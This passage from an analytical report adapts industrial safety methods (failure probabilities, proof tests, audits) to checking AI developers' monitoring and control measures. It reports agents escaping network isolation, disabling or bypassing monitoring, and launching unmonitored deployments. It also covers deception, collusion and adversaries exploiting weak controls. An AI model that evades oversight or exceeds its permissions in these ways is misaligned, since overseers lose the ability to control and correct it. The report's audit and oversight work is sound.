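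Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, warn that the method gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate, even when analysts follow the rules, and that many analysts do not follow them. Bridges and Dowell helped to create the method. A common fault is to copy PFDs from a handbook without checking that the equipment on site performs that well. Analysts can also misjudge the harm. Before the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, most would have expected an overfilled petrol tank to cause a fire around the tank, and would have thought the barriers now considered necessary were excessive. The spill at Buncefield caused massive explosions and about £1 billion of losses.

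### Breaking one control into a chain

A single PFD can hide several steps, each with its own way of failing. For a monitoring control, a useful breakdown is:

success = coverage × availability × detection × response

- Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that occur in traffic the monitor is set up to receive.
- Availability is the share of those actions that occur while the monitor is running.
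- Detection is the share of the remaining actions for which the monitor raises an alert.
- Response is the share of those alerts that lead somebody to stop the action in time.

Suppose the four figures are 0.95, 0.99, 0.80 and 0.90. Their product is 0.677, so the control succeeds only 68% of the time, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. Its PFD is 0.32, too high even for SIL 1. To reach the 95% success rate in the alert-and-stop standard, four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed 98.7% of the time.

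The breakdown also shows which repairs are worthwhile. Perfect availability would raise the success rate only from 68% to 68.4%, whereas perfect detection would raise it to 85%. Coverage limits how much the later steps can achieve. If coverage is 75%, METR's lower estimate for OpenAI, and dangerous actions are spread evenly across the traffic, even a perfect detector would miss a quarter of them.

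Developers are most likely to publish the detection figure, because they can measure it on a test set. Bridges and colleagues describe the same habit in chemical plants, where engineers quote the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a pressure relief valve and forget the isolation valves next to it. Studies at several companies put the relief valve's own PFD between 0.001 and 0.02. The chance that somebody had left an isolation valve shut, disabling the relief valve, was between 0.01 and 0.04, even though the isolation valves were tagged as sealed open. The committee behind an industry guideline therefore set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a site proves by independent audit that its error rate is below 0.005, or installs a more reliable safeguard. An auditor of an AI company could reasonably adopt a similar rule and not credit a classifier with its test score until the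 company shows how often staff switch it off or route traffic around it.

### Dormant failures and proof tests

A shutdown procedure can break months before anybody needs it. Engineers call this a dormant failure and look for it with proof tests, which are trials of the control at set intervals.

The average PFD follows from the failure rate and the test interval. Suppose a control breaks λ times a year on average and staff test it every T years, repairing any fault they find. If λT is small, the chance that the control breaks between two tests is about λT. A break is equally likely at any moment, so on average it happens halfway through the interval and leaves the control useless for the other half. This gives:

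average PFD ≈ λT / 2

A shutdown procedure that breaks once every two years (λ = 0.5) has an average PFD of about 25% with yearly tests, 2.1% with monthly tests and 0.5% with weekly tests. The exact figure for yearly tests is 21%, because the approximation is too high when λT is large. A draft of part of the standard, IEC (1997), tabulates average PFDs for test intervals of six months, one year and two years. These intervals may suit a valve, but they may be too long for an AI company, which can change its software several times a day.

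Tests can miss faults, and PR electronics, an equipment maker, lists test coverage alongside the test interval as an important variable. Suppose the monthly test finds 80% of faults, because it stops one copy of an agent but never checks the copies running in another data centre. The other 20% stay hidden until a full yearly drill. The average PFD is then 0.8 × 2.1% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 6.7%, and three quarters of it comes from the faults the monthly test misses.

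Testing can also make a control unavailable. If each test takes the shutdown procedure out of service for an hour, weekly tests make it unavailable for 0.6% of the year, slightly more than the 0.5% lost to dormant failures with weekly testing. Testing more often than weekly would then make the control less reliable overall.

The formula also uses a constant failure rate, but software usually breaks when somebody changes it. A developer should therefore test a control after every relevant change as well as on a schedule.

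### Estimating a PFD from trials

If a control fails k times in n trials, the obvious estimate of its PFD is k/n, but when n is small the true PFD could be much higher or lower. Suppose the alert-and-stop barrier fails 5 of 100 drills, which just meets its standard. The exact 95% interval for its PFD runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The upper end is the PFD at which there is a 2.5% chance of 5 or fewer failures in 100 drills, and the lower end is the PFD at which there is a 2.5% chance of 5 or more. The barrier's true PFD could therefore be more than twice the 5% that the standard is meant to guarantee.

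A run of trials without a failure gives an estimate of zero, which nobody should believe. The zero-failure bound replaces it with the highest PFD still compatible with the run. If the PFD is p, the chance of success in one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

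For any higher PFD, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. After 10 clean trials the bound is 26%, and after 100 it is 3.0%. For long runs it is close to 3/n. (The bound puts the whole 5% on one side, whereas the exact interval above splits it between two.)

Rearranging the formula gives the number of trials an auditor should ask for. The last column allows for one failure, also at 95% confidence.

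| PFD to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |
| 0.0001 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

An automated test can send 30,000 requests to a classifier overnight, but a team may manage only a few dozen realistic drills of its engineers a year. It is therefore practically impossible to show by testing alone that human responses have a very low probability of failure on demand (PFD). Teams need other methods to assess failures too rare to appear in any feasible number of trials.

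Staff should fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose they plan 59 drills but extend to 93 if they see one failure. A barrier with a PFD of exactly 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The trials must also resemble real demands and be independent of one another. A thousand slightly reworded versions of one dangerous request may provide little more evidence than a single trial. If the developer repairs the control after a failure, the earlier trials tested a control that no longer exists, so the count should start again.

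Operating records can supplement trials if they are complete. Bridges and colleagues find that some plants don't count a failure that staff discovered and corrected before it caused trouble. This makes the equipment look more reliable than it is, because the control would have failed if it had been needed before the fault was corrected. They also argue that a site should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but the industry reports about 2. Most plants have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

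### When controls fail together

Two controls that each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 fail together on 1% of demands if they are independent (0.1 × 0.1). A common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several controls fail at once, raises that figure. If 10% of each control's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, that cause makes them fail together on 1% of demands (0.1 × 0.1). Each control also fails independently on 9% of demands, and these failures coincide on 0.81% of demands (0.09 × 0.09). The total is about 1.8%.

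The 10% share is an assumption, but it shows why additional controls can help less than expected. A third control with the same PFD and the same shared cause would reduce the joint failure rate only to 1.07%, and no number of further controls could bring it below 1%. The effect is proportionally larger for better controls. With PFDs of 0.001, the two controls would fail together once in a million demands if they were independent, but about once in 10,000 with the 10% share.

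Sometimes an auditor can identify the shared part and count it once. In the illustrative bow-tie, the alert and stop (PFD 0.05) and the clean-up (say 0.1) both protect against continuing harm, and both begin with the same monitor. If the monitor misses 4% of escapes, the two barriers fail together at least 4% of the time, compared with the 0.5% obtained by multiplying their PFDs. Jahanian recommends a fault tree for such cases because it can represent the shared part explicitly.

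People are a common source of dependence. Britain's workplace safety regulator warns in a presentation that it is hard to show that an operator's tasks are independent (HSE, 2016). Bridges and colleagues say an analyst may count any one work group only once in a scenario. If the engineers who approve exceptions to the isolation also handle the alerts, a tired or badly informed shift could defeat both barriers.

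For AI controls, the type of demand matters at least as much. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model a system with three layers: the model's own refusals, an input classifier and an output filter. With their illustrative figures, 6% of malicious instructions typed by a user get through all three layers, compared with 42% of those hidden in a document that the system retrieves, largely because the document does not pass through the input classifier. They also point out that two layers can fail together because they share a model or because neither can process a particular language.

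Differences in how hard attacks are to stop can make controls fail together even when nothing connects them. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to stop and get past each of two controls 1% of the time, while the other 10% are hard to stop and get past each control 91% of the time. Each control has an average PFD of 0.1. The controls are independent within each group, but overall they fail together 8.3% of the time because the same attacks are hard for both to stop. An auditor who knew only the two averages and multiplied them would have predicted 1%.

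The usual remedy is to make the controls different from one another. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how ATLAS, a large particle detector at CERN, has a safety system that is separate from the system that runs the detector and can shut equipment down on its own. An AI developer could similarly run its monitor on another company's model, with separate infrastructure and staff, and measure how often both controls miss the same attack.

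Dependence between failures matters much less in a chain where every step has to work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) considers an invented care robot with three such layers, which succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. It puts the chance that all three succeed at 77% or more, however their failures are related. Multiplying the three rates, which assumes the failures are independent, gives 79%. An auditor can therefore be fairly relaxed about assuming independence along a chain, but should worry about it between backup controls.

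### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Developers increasingly rely on several alignment techniques at once, which are methods meant to make AI systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where any one working would be enough to ensure safety. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.0000000001. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is still 0.1, so nine of the techniques add nothing. With a common-cause share of only 10%, the arithmetic above gives about a 1% probability that all ten fail.

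Dung and Mai then ask which of seven conditions could make each of seven techniques fail:

- Cost: developers are unwilling to pay for safety, for example by accepting a weaker model.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: a model starts early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine checks on one another.
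- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in many areas.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training rewards answers that people rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
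| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI does the rating, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to ideas such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
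| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | Cost, generalisation |

The three techniques that are cheapest to add to current training share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but would be expensive. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, although dangerous generalisation could defeat both.

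Dung and Mai stress that these judgements are tentative, and some entries are debatable. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also don't estimate probabilities. A shared weakness is a good reason to expect two techniques to fail together, but it doesn't show where between 0.0000000001 and 0.1 the real figure lies. Their comparison leaves out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which may have different weaknesses.

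### Adversaries and capable agents

The calculations so far treat failures as random, so a demand is no more likely to come when a control is weak than when it is strong. But an attacker looks for times when a control is weak, and a capable agent may do the same.

The illustrative isolation has a PFD of 0.001 because it stands open for one hour in 1,000. That figure is correct for an agent that tries once, at a random time. But an agent that tries every minute during a 100-hour test will find any 15-minute opening that occurs. With four such openings per 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one during the test is about 33%. The effective PFD for that test is therefore about 330 times higher, although the isolation itself has not changed.

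Repeated attempts similarly raise the chance that other controls will fail at least once. A classifier that misses 1% of dangerous requests will let at least one of 100 independent attempts through 63% of the time. Once attackers find a method that works, they can repeat it, and the miss rate for that method may be close to 100%. In the example of easy and hard attacks, an attacker who learns which attacks are hard will use only those, and the two controls will then fail together 83% of the time.

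An attacker can also create a common cause of failure. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) presents a bow-tie diagram for the control of a dam's spillway gate. Barriers that looked independent when the causes were accidental shared a network that one intruder could compromise. The paper also describes an April 2025 attack on a Norwegian dam, in which hackers exploited a weak password on a control interface and opened the floodgates for four hours.

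Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, call probabilistic risk analysis impractical for systems built on large language models, particularly against adversaries who adapt. The analysis requires a list of everything that could go wrong and the frequency of each failure, and neither exists for these systems. They recommend strategies that don't need these numbers, including using several different filters, designing systems to default to a safe state, and limiting what an intruder can reach. These strategies don't tell an auditor how much protection is enough. Gutfraind and Bier accept that probabilistic methods may become more useful as data accumulate.

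*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the probabilities but makes them conditional. In its bow-ties for self-driving vehicles, a barrier's chance of success depends on the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings. Automatic emergency braking, for example, becomes less reliable as rain gets heavier and does not work at all if the radar has failed. In 600 simulated drives, the risk estimates correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred. This supports using conditional PFDs when conditions change, but it is little evidence of how well they would work against an intelligent opponent, who could choose to act when a barrier is weak.

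A PFD for an AI control can still be meaningful if it specifies the attacker. A developer might report that none of 100 outside testers got past a classifier, given 40 hours each and no knowledge of how it worked. If the testers worked independently, the PFD against such an attacker is at most 3% by the zero-failure bound. Each tester's whole 40-hour effort counts as one trial, so thousands of related prompts aren't treated as separate evidence. The figure would not apply to an attacker with 400 hours or inside knowledge, and it would no longer hold once somebody published a method that worked.

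A capable agent may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. More trials of the same kind would then narrow the interval around the wrong PFD. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by testing the controls against an agent instructed to defeat them, which removes the need to guess whether it would try. The resulting PFD describes how well the controls hold against that agent's abilities, so the developer would have to measure it again for a more capable one.

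## Inspecting whether a declared control is in place

A control with a low probability of failure on demand (PFD) is little help if somebody has switched it off, so an auditor also has to check that it is in place. Financial auditors have long had a procedure for this, and information security auditors use it too. It suits AI controls quite well because the evidence is familiar: settings, logs and what staff do.

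### Six steps from a claim to a tested control

Suppose the invented developer that tests hacking agents writes in its safety policy that "exceptions to our network isolation are temporary". An auditor would check this in six steps:

1. Extract the claim. The auditor copies the exact words with their source and date, because companies revise their policies and a paraphrase may promise more than the company did.
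2. Restate it as a checkable standard, such as "every exception closes within 24 hours of opening". The company has to agree that this is what it meant.
3. Walk through one case. The auditor follows a single exception from an engineer's request to its closure, asks each person what they did, and looks at the records they left.
4. Inspect the configuration. The auditor reads the live firewall settings to see whether exceptions expire automatically or somebody has to remember to close them.
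5. Re-perform the control. Staff open a harmless exception while the auditor watches, and a day later the auditor checks from inside the environment that it has closed.
6. Sample the records. The auditor draws exceptions at random from the past six months and checks how long each one stayed open.

The walk-through shows that the process exists and where it leaves records. Inspection and re-performance give firmer evidence, but only about the day of the visit, while sampling covers months.

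Extracting the claim can be hard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which no record could contradict. In a heading in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI promises to "closely monitor behavior" during internal deployment, which is reasonable for a heading but too vague to audit. If the company offers nothing more precise, the auditor should report that nobody can check the claim, rather than invent a standard the company never accepted. The wording can also matter in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

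### SOC 2 reports, Type I and Type II

SOC 2 is a common information-security audit, conducted under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, over related matters such as privacy. In a Type I report, the firm gives its opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type II report, the firm also tests whether the controls operated over a period, usually three to twelve months.

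Suppose that on 1 March the developer's firewall is set to close exceptions automatically. On 9 March an engineer turns this setting off for a long test, and nobody turns it back on until 20 April. A Type I report dated 1 March would still be correct. A Type II report for January to June would cover the six weeks without automatic closure, and a random sample of exceptions would almost certainly include some from those weeks.

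Even a clean Type II report may not cover the control that matters. The audited company writes the description of the system that the audit firm examines, so an AI developer could have an excellent report on its passwords and customer database even though nobody has looked at its agent monitoring. A reader should ask for the description as well as the verdict. Even when a monitor is covered, an ordinary SOC 2 test would provide little evidence of how well it works, because the test would focus on whether staff kept the monitor running and followed up on its alerts.

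### Why 59 records

A deviation is a record showing that the control did not meet its standard. If an auditor draws 59 records at random and finds no deviations, the deviation rate is below 5% at 95% confidence. This is the zero-failure bound applied to records. If 5% of the records were deviations, the chance of drawing 59 without one would be 4.8% (0.95⁵⁹).

A single deviation among the 59 raises the bound to 7.8%. If only 100 records exist, 45 clean ones are enough, because they make up a large share of the total. The auditor counts a sampled record that is missing or lacks a timestamp as a deviation, so that a company can't improve its results by losing its worst records.

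The bound is an average over the period, so it can hide a short, complete failure. Suppose notifications from a monitor failed for 3 days out of 180, while alerts continued to enter the log at the usual rate. A random sample of 59 alerts would include none from those days 37% of the time. If the monitor itself was off, the sample could never reveal the failure, because there would be no alerts from those days to sample.

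To find such missing records, auditors start from a list that the control did not produce. For example, the system that allocates computing power records every agent run. The auditor can draw 59 runs at random from that list and look for each one in the monitor's log. If all 59 are there, the auditor can be 95% confident that the monitor missed fewer than 5% of runs. Staff reports are another independent list. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a framework under which any OpenAI employee can flag misalignment (a model acting in ways its developers did not intend) for investigation. An event that an employee flagged but the monitor did not is worth investigating, because the monitor either never received that traffic or failed to detect the problem.

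### OpenAI's alert-and-pause standard

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a plan to expand its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams receive a page and cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

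One strength of the pause rule is that staff who are unsure have to stop the run. But an auditor would need to settle several points before testing it. A "goal" has no threshold for failure, so the company should agree to one, such as 95% of notifications on time. The time allowed for notification is counted from when the activity is discovered, which may be well after the agent acted. The plan also doesn't specify whether "the relevant activity" means one run or every run of the same model.

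With those points settled, the audit might look like this:

| Standard | Records to request | What counts as a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff receive a notification within 30 minutes | Times of the agent's action, the monitor's flag and the delivery to a named person | Delivery after 30 minutes; delivery to an inbox that nobody was watching |
| The most severe alerts page staff at any hour | Severity grade and any changes to it; duty roster; times at which the page arrived and somebody acknowledged it | A page that waited until morning; a grade that somebody lowered without giving a reason |
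| Within 30 minutes of the page, staff show that the alert is false or pause the activity | Time, author and grounds of the decision; the computing system's record of when the run stopped | A run still going after 30 minutes with no finding; a dismissal without evidence; a pause that left some copies running |

If staff take 50 minutes to correctly dismiss an alert while the run continues, this is a deviation even though nothing was wrong, because the standard governs what staff do before they know whether there is a problem. The auditor should also check that the different systems' clocks agree, since a five-minute error is large compared with a 30-minute limit.

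A company could meet both limits and still be slow to pause an agent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its most closely watched traffic at least every 30 minutes. An agent that misbehaved just after one check might then continue for 30 minutes until the next check, 30 more until the notification and another 30 until the pause. The company would have stayed within its limits while the agent ran for 90 minutes, plus the time the monitor needs to process the traffic.

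For the walk-through, an auditor could use a real case from September 2026, in which a model in training got past a network restriction and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, which is well within the notification goal. The auditor would still want to know when the reviewer reached a decision and when the run stopped. Because OpenAI chose to publicise this case, it shows that the control can work but not how often it does.

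The pause rule depends heavily on how OpenAI grades its alerts. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only alerts at the top severity level page the security team immediately. As a result, an alert graded too low may never start the pause clock. When OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that internal agents had disabled parts of its monitoring, it did not class those incidents among its most severe, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. An auditor should therefore draw a separate sample of lower-graded alerts and have a second reviewer grade them without seeing the original grades.

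The most severe alerts may be too rare to sample. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, describes an earlier OpenAI monitor for coding agents that analysed tens of millions of sessions in five months. It raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. With a record like that, an auditor would have no genuine pauses to examine and would have to ask for unannounced drills:

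- A simulated severe alert arrives at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.
- The evidence is ambiguous, so that staff cannot honestly rule out a problem within 30 minutes.
- The person on duty does not answer.
- The run to be paused has copies in several data centres.

The ambiguous alert is probably the most useful drill, because it tests whether staff pause an expensive run when they are unsure. The unanswered page tests a system that ends an evaluation when nobody responds quickly to an alert. OpenAI was still building this system in August, and until it is running, an auditor should list it as planned and give no credit for it.

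### Workloads outside a control

A coverage figure depends on which activity the company includes in the total. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring of reasoning concentrated on internal coding and much less on research workloads. Monitoring every coding agent would therefore still have left many research runs unmonitored.

OpenAI's more recent statements also describe different sets of workloads. The August plan aims to cover every workload that connects a model to tools. Business Today reports that by late October the company monitored all frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) and evaluations, along with internal use of Codex, its coding agent. A research agent that uses tools but belongs to none of those groups would be included in the August aim but not in the October list. An auditor has to ask which set the company claims to cover, then compare it with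 an independent inventory of what is running.

The inventory has to update automatically because agents can start new workloads. Zorz reports that OpenAI had seen several cases in which an agent launched a deployment with monitoring turned off, though the agent itself was still monitored. OpenAI plans to require a safety case for each category of workload, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that its monitoring is adequate. It plans to terminate workloads that do not meet this requirement.

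Some gaps are openly declared. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, documentation for outside developers, divides their requests into three groups by the interface they use. OpenAI monitors the first group and can automatically stop the conversation. It monitors the second and can send an alert, but doesn't stop those requests automatically. The third is outside this monitoring system, although other safety checks still apply. A customer who reads only that OpenAI monitors its agents could easily assume that every request gets the fullest protection. OpenAI also warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the request does not undo the action.

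An exemption can be justified. For example, OpenAI runs its hacking evaluations without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because the classifiers would hide what the model can do. Those runs then depend more on isolation, so an auditor should test the isolation more strictly for them. Each exemption should have a reason, an owner, an expiry date and a named control that compensates for it, and an auditor should treat any exemption that nobody can explain as a deviation.

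Traffic that is exempt from one stage of a control can receive more scrutiny as a result. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of monitoring, beginning with probes that look for suspicious patterns inside the model. According to NDTV Profit, frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer in the next layer. For other traffic, OpenAI sends a random 5% of what passes the probes to further review. An auditor can check this by counting how many of those items were sent. If a million items passed the probes, about 50,000 should have gone on to review, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 430. A count of 47,000 would suggest that some traffic was not reaching the reviewer.

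### Drift and controls that are silently off

Configuration drift is the gradual movement of a system's settings away from what its owners approved. It usually happens without bad intent. OpenAI attributes accidental security gaps to human error, to several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, and to engineers who do not realise that a change affects security. An audit can go out of date in the same way. Brundage and colleagues argue that findings should state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

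A simple defence is to store the approved settings and have a program compare them with the live ones every hour. This finds edits to the settings, but it can miss a monitor that still has the approved settings and has stopped receiving traffic. The fault is easy to overlook because a broken monitor sends no alerts, and neither does a working monitor with nothing to report.

Regular test signals can show whether a control is working. A program sends a harmless, recognisable event through the control and checks for the expected response. These are frequent, automated versions of the proof tests that engineers use to find dormant failures. With hourly signals, a complete breakdown would normally be noticed within about an hour. The signals also leave a record that an auditor can examine in full. Hourly signals over 180 days should produce 4,320 responses, and each missing response marks a period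 when the control may have been down.

The test signals should enter by the same route as real traffic and cover every category of workload, including new ones. The check should take place where a person would receive the alert, because a monitor can keep writing to its log after its notifications have stopped. The monitored agents should not be able to interfere with the program that sends the signals, since some agents have already disabled monitoring. OpenAI's August plan includes automated probes of this general kind, which are meant to test regularly whether controls are operating as intended.

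A returned signal shows only that the connection works. The monitor may detect the test event because somebody programmed it to, but still miss a dangerous action unlike any of its previous inputs.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics of compliance audits would say that these checks measure paperwork. A company could meet the 30-minute goal by making its monitor less sensitive, which would give staff fewer alerts and more time for each. Staff could also dismiss difficult alerts just before the deadline to avoid pausing an expensive run. Both would improve the audit results while making the company less safe. Brundage and colleagues support auditing, but they list the risk of it becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges.

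The objection applies to audits that only check timestamps. A company with a nearly useless monitor could pass every inspection described here if the monitor ran continuously and staff answered its few alerts on time. But an inspection can still find serious faults with little effort. For example, METR found a gap in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring, and an auditor can check coverage without testing the monitor's accuracy.

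Auditors can also make superficial compliance harder. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting those a company has chosen. For the alert-and-pause standard, an auditor could track alerts per thousand runs as well as response times, and ask for an explanation if the alert rate falls after a change to the monitor. A cluster of dismissals just before the deadline would be another warning sign. The auditor could give those cases to an independent reviewer, without the original verdicts, and see how many the reviewer would have paused.

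OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, while describing full safety cases as an aspiration. Such documents would give auditors more precise claims to test. They would also give busy staff more forms to fill in, and an auditor who only checks that the forms are complete will learn little about the controls. Auditors would learn more by picking a few claims from each document, without warning, and re-performing the controls behind them.

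## Outside audits of AI companies

An auditor can re-perform a control only if the company gives them access, and outsiders have had very different amounts of it. Some read only the published policies, while others now have a desk and a company laptop. Their level of access largely determines what they can conclude about the controls.

### Scorecards of published documents

Outside groups can score AI companies with almost no inside access. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades leading developers in its AI Safety Index and surveys them about their practices. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which describe what the companies will do as their models become more dangerous.

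The Future of Life Institute asks companies in its survey whether they commissioned outside tests before releasing a particular model and, if so, from whom. OpenAI answered that US and UK government institutes, METR and two other private groups had tested its o3 model. It said it reports their findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant". A scorer could confirm with the testers that the tests took place, but OpenAI decides which findings are relevant.

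Other scorecards rely on documents alone. For example, the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, answers a question about how Anthropic collects training data by quoting the document Anthropic published with Claude 4. This is a fair way to grade transparency, which depends on what the company has disclosed.

Scorecards based on companies' public statements are a poor way to grade controls. A scorer can give OpenAI credit for its 30-minute notification goal, but would give the same credit whether staff received 95% of notifications on time or 50%. A company that lists the traffic its monitor doesn't cover may even score worse than one that says only that it monitors its agents.

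Scorecards are still useful for finding controls that a company has never claimed to have. They also cover many companies with little effort, and an auditor can use them to choose which claims to test first.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. These evaluators usually tested a model once and seldom examined the controls around it or how the company managed risk. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit.

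| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, with classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, safety documents, records of past incidents, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
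| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

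Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. A higher level means the auditor is more confident in the finding, even if the finding is that the controls are very poor.

For an audit of controls, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor can find a classifier that plainly fails by testing with it on and off. But the auditor would probably not discover that staff had turned off a monitor for research runs, because an AAL-1 audit cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and its everyday practice. An AAL-2 audit can detect such gaps in the areas the auditor examines. AAL-2 is also the first level at which the auditor typically sees information on previous incidents, so an audit that uses incident data needs at least AAL-2 access or a company willing to give more than AAL-1 access.

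An AAL-2 auditor can still misjudge a company after assessing one of its systems correctly. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor finds that the best-known product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal model with wider permissions.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-3, auditors would need records that account for a company's computing power well enough to reveal any large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 has to work even against a rich company determined to cheat. Its methods, which draw on how arms-control treaties are verified, would include destroying samples of hardware to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

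### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Brundage and colleagues count a METR review of Anthropic's work among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had written a report on sabotage risk, the danger that its models might secretly work against it, and METR assessed whether the report's argument was sound. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

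METR (2026) later reviewed the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw an unredacted version, so it could comment on what Anthropic had removed from the public one. Readers of only the public version can't judge whether a missing passage would have changed the conclusion.

This check doesn't always cover everything withheld. In another Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, the section on AI systems that automate research relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which the public saw only in summary. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out.

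### The Frontier Risk Report

In those reviews, METR responded to an argument that the company had chosen. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR set its own question. The report was a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

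Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the company's approval for any non-public information that would be published, and then wrote the public report.

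METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Means covered the harmful actions the agents could take, which METR assessed with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure (*Progress Report*, 2026). Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially where they could easily check their progress. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.

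To assess motive, METR collected incidents in which agents had misbehaved. Some came from public documents, some from private reports by the companies, and others from agents cheating in METR's own tests. METR placed each incident on two scales:

- Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of an isolated environment or using resources it was not meant to have.
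- Deceptiveness is how much the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to a user or erasing evidence.

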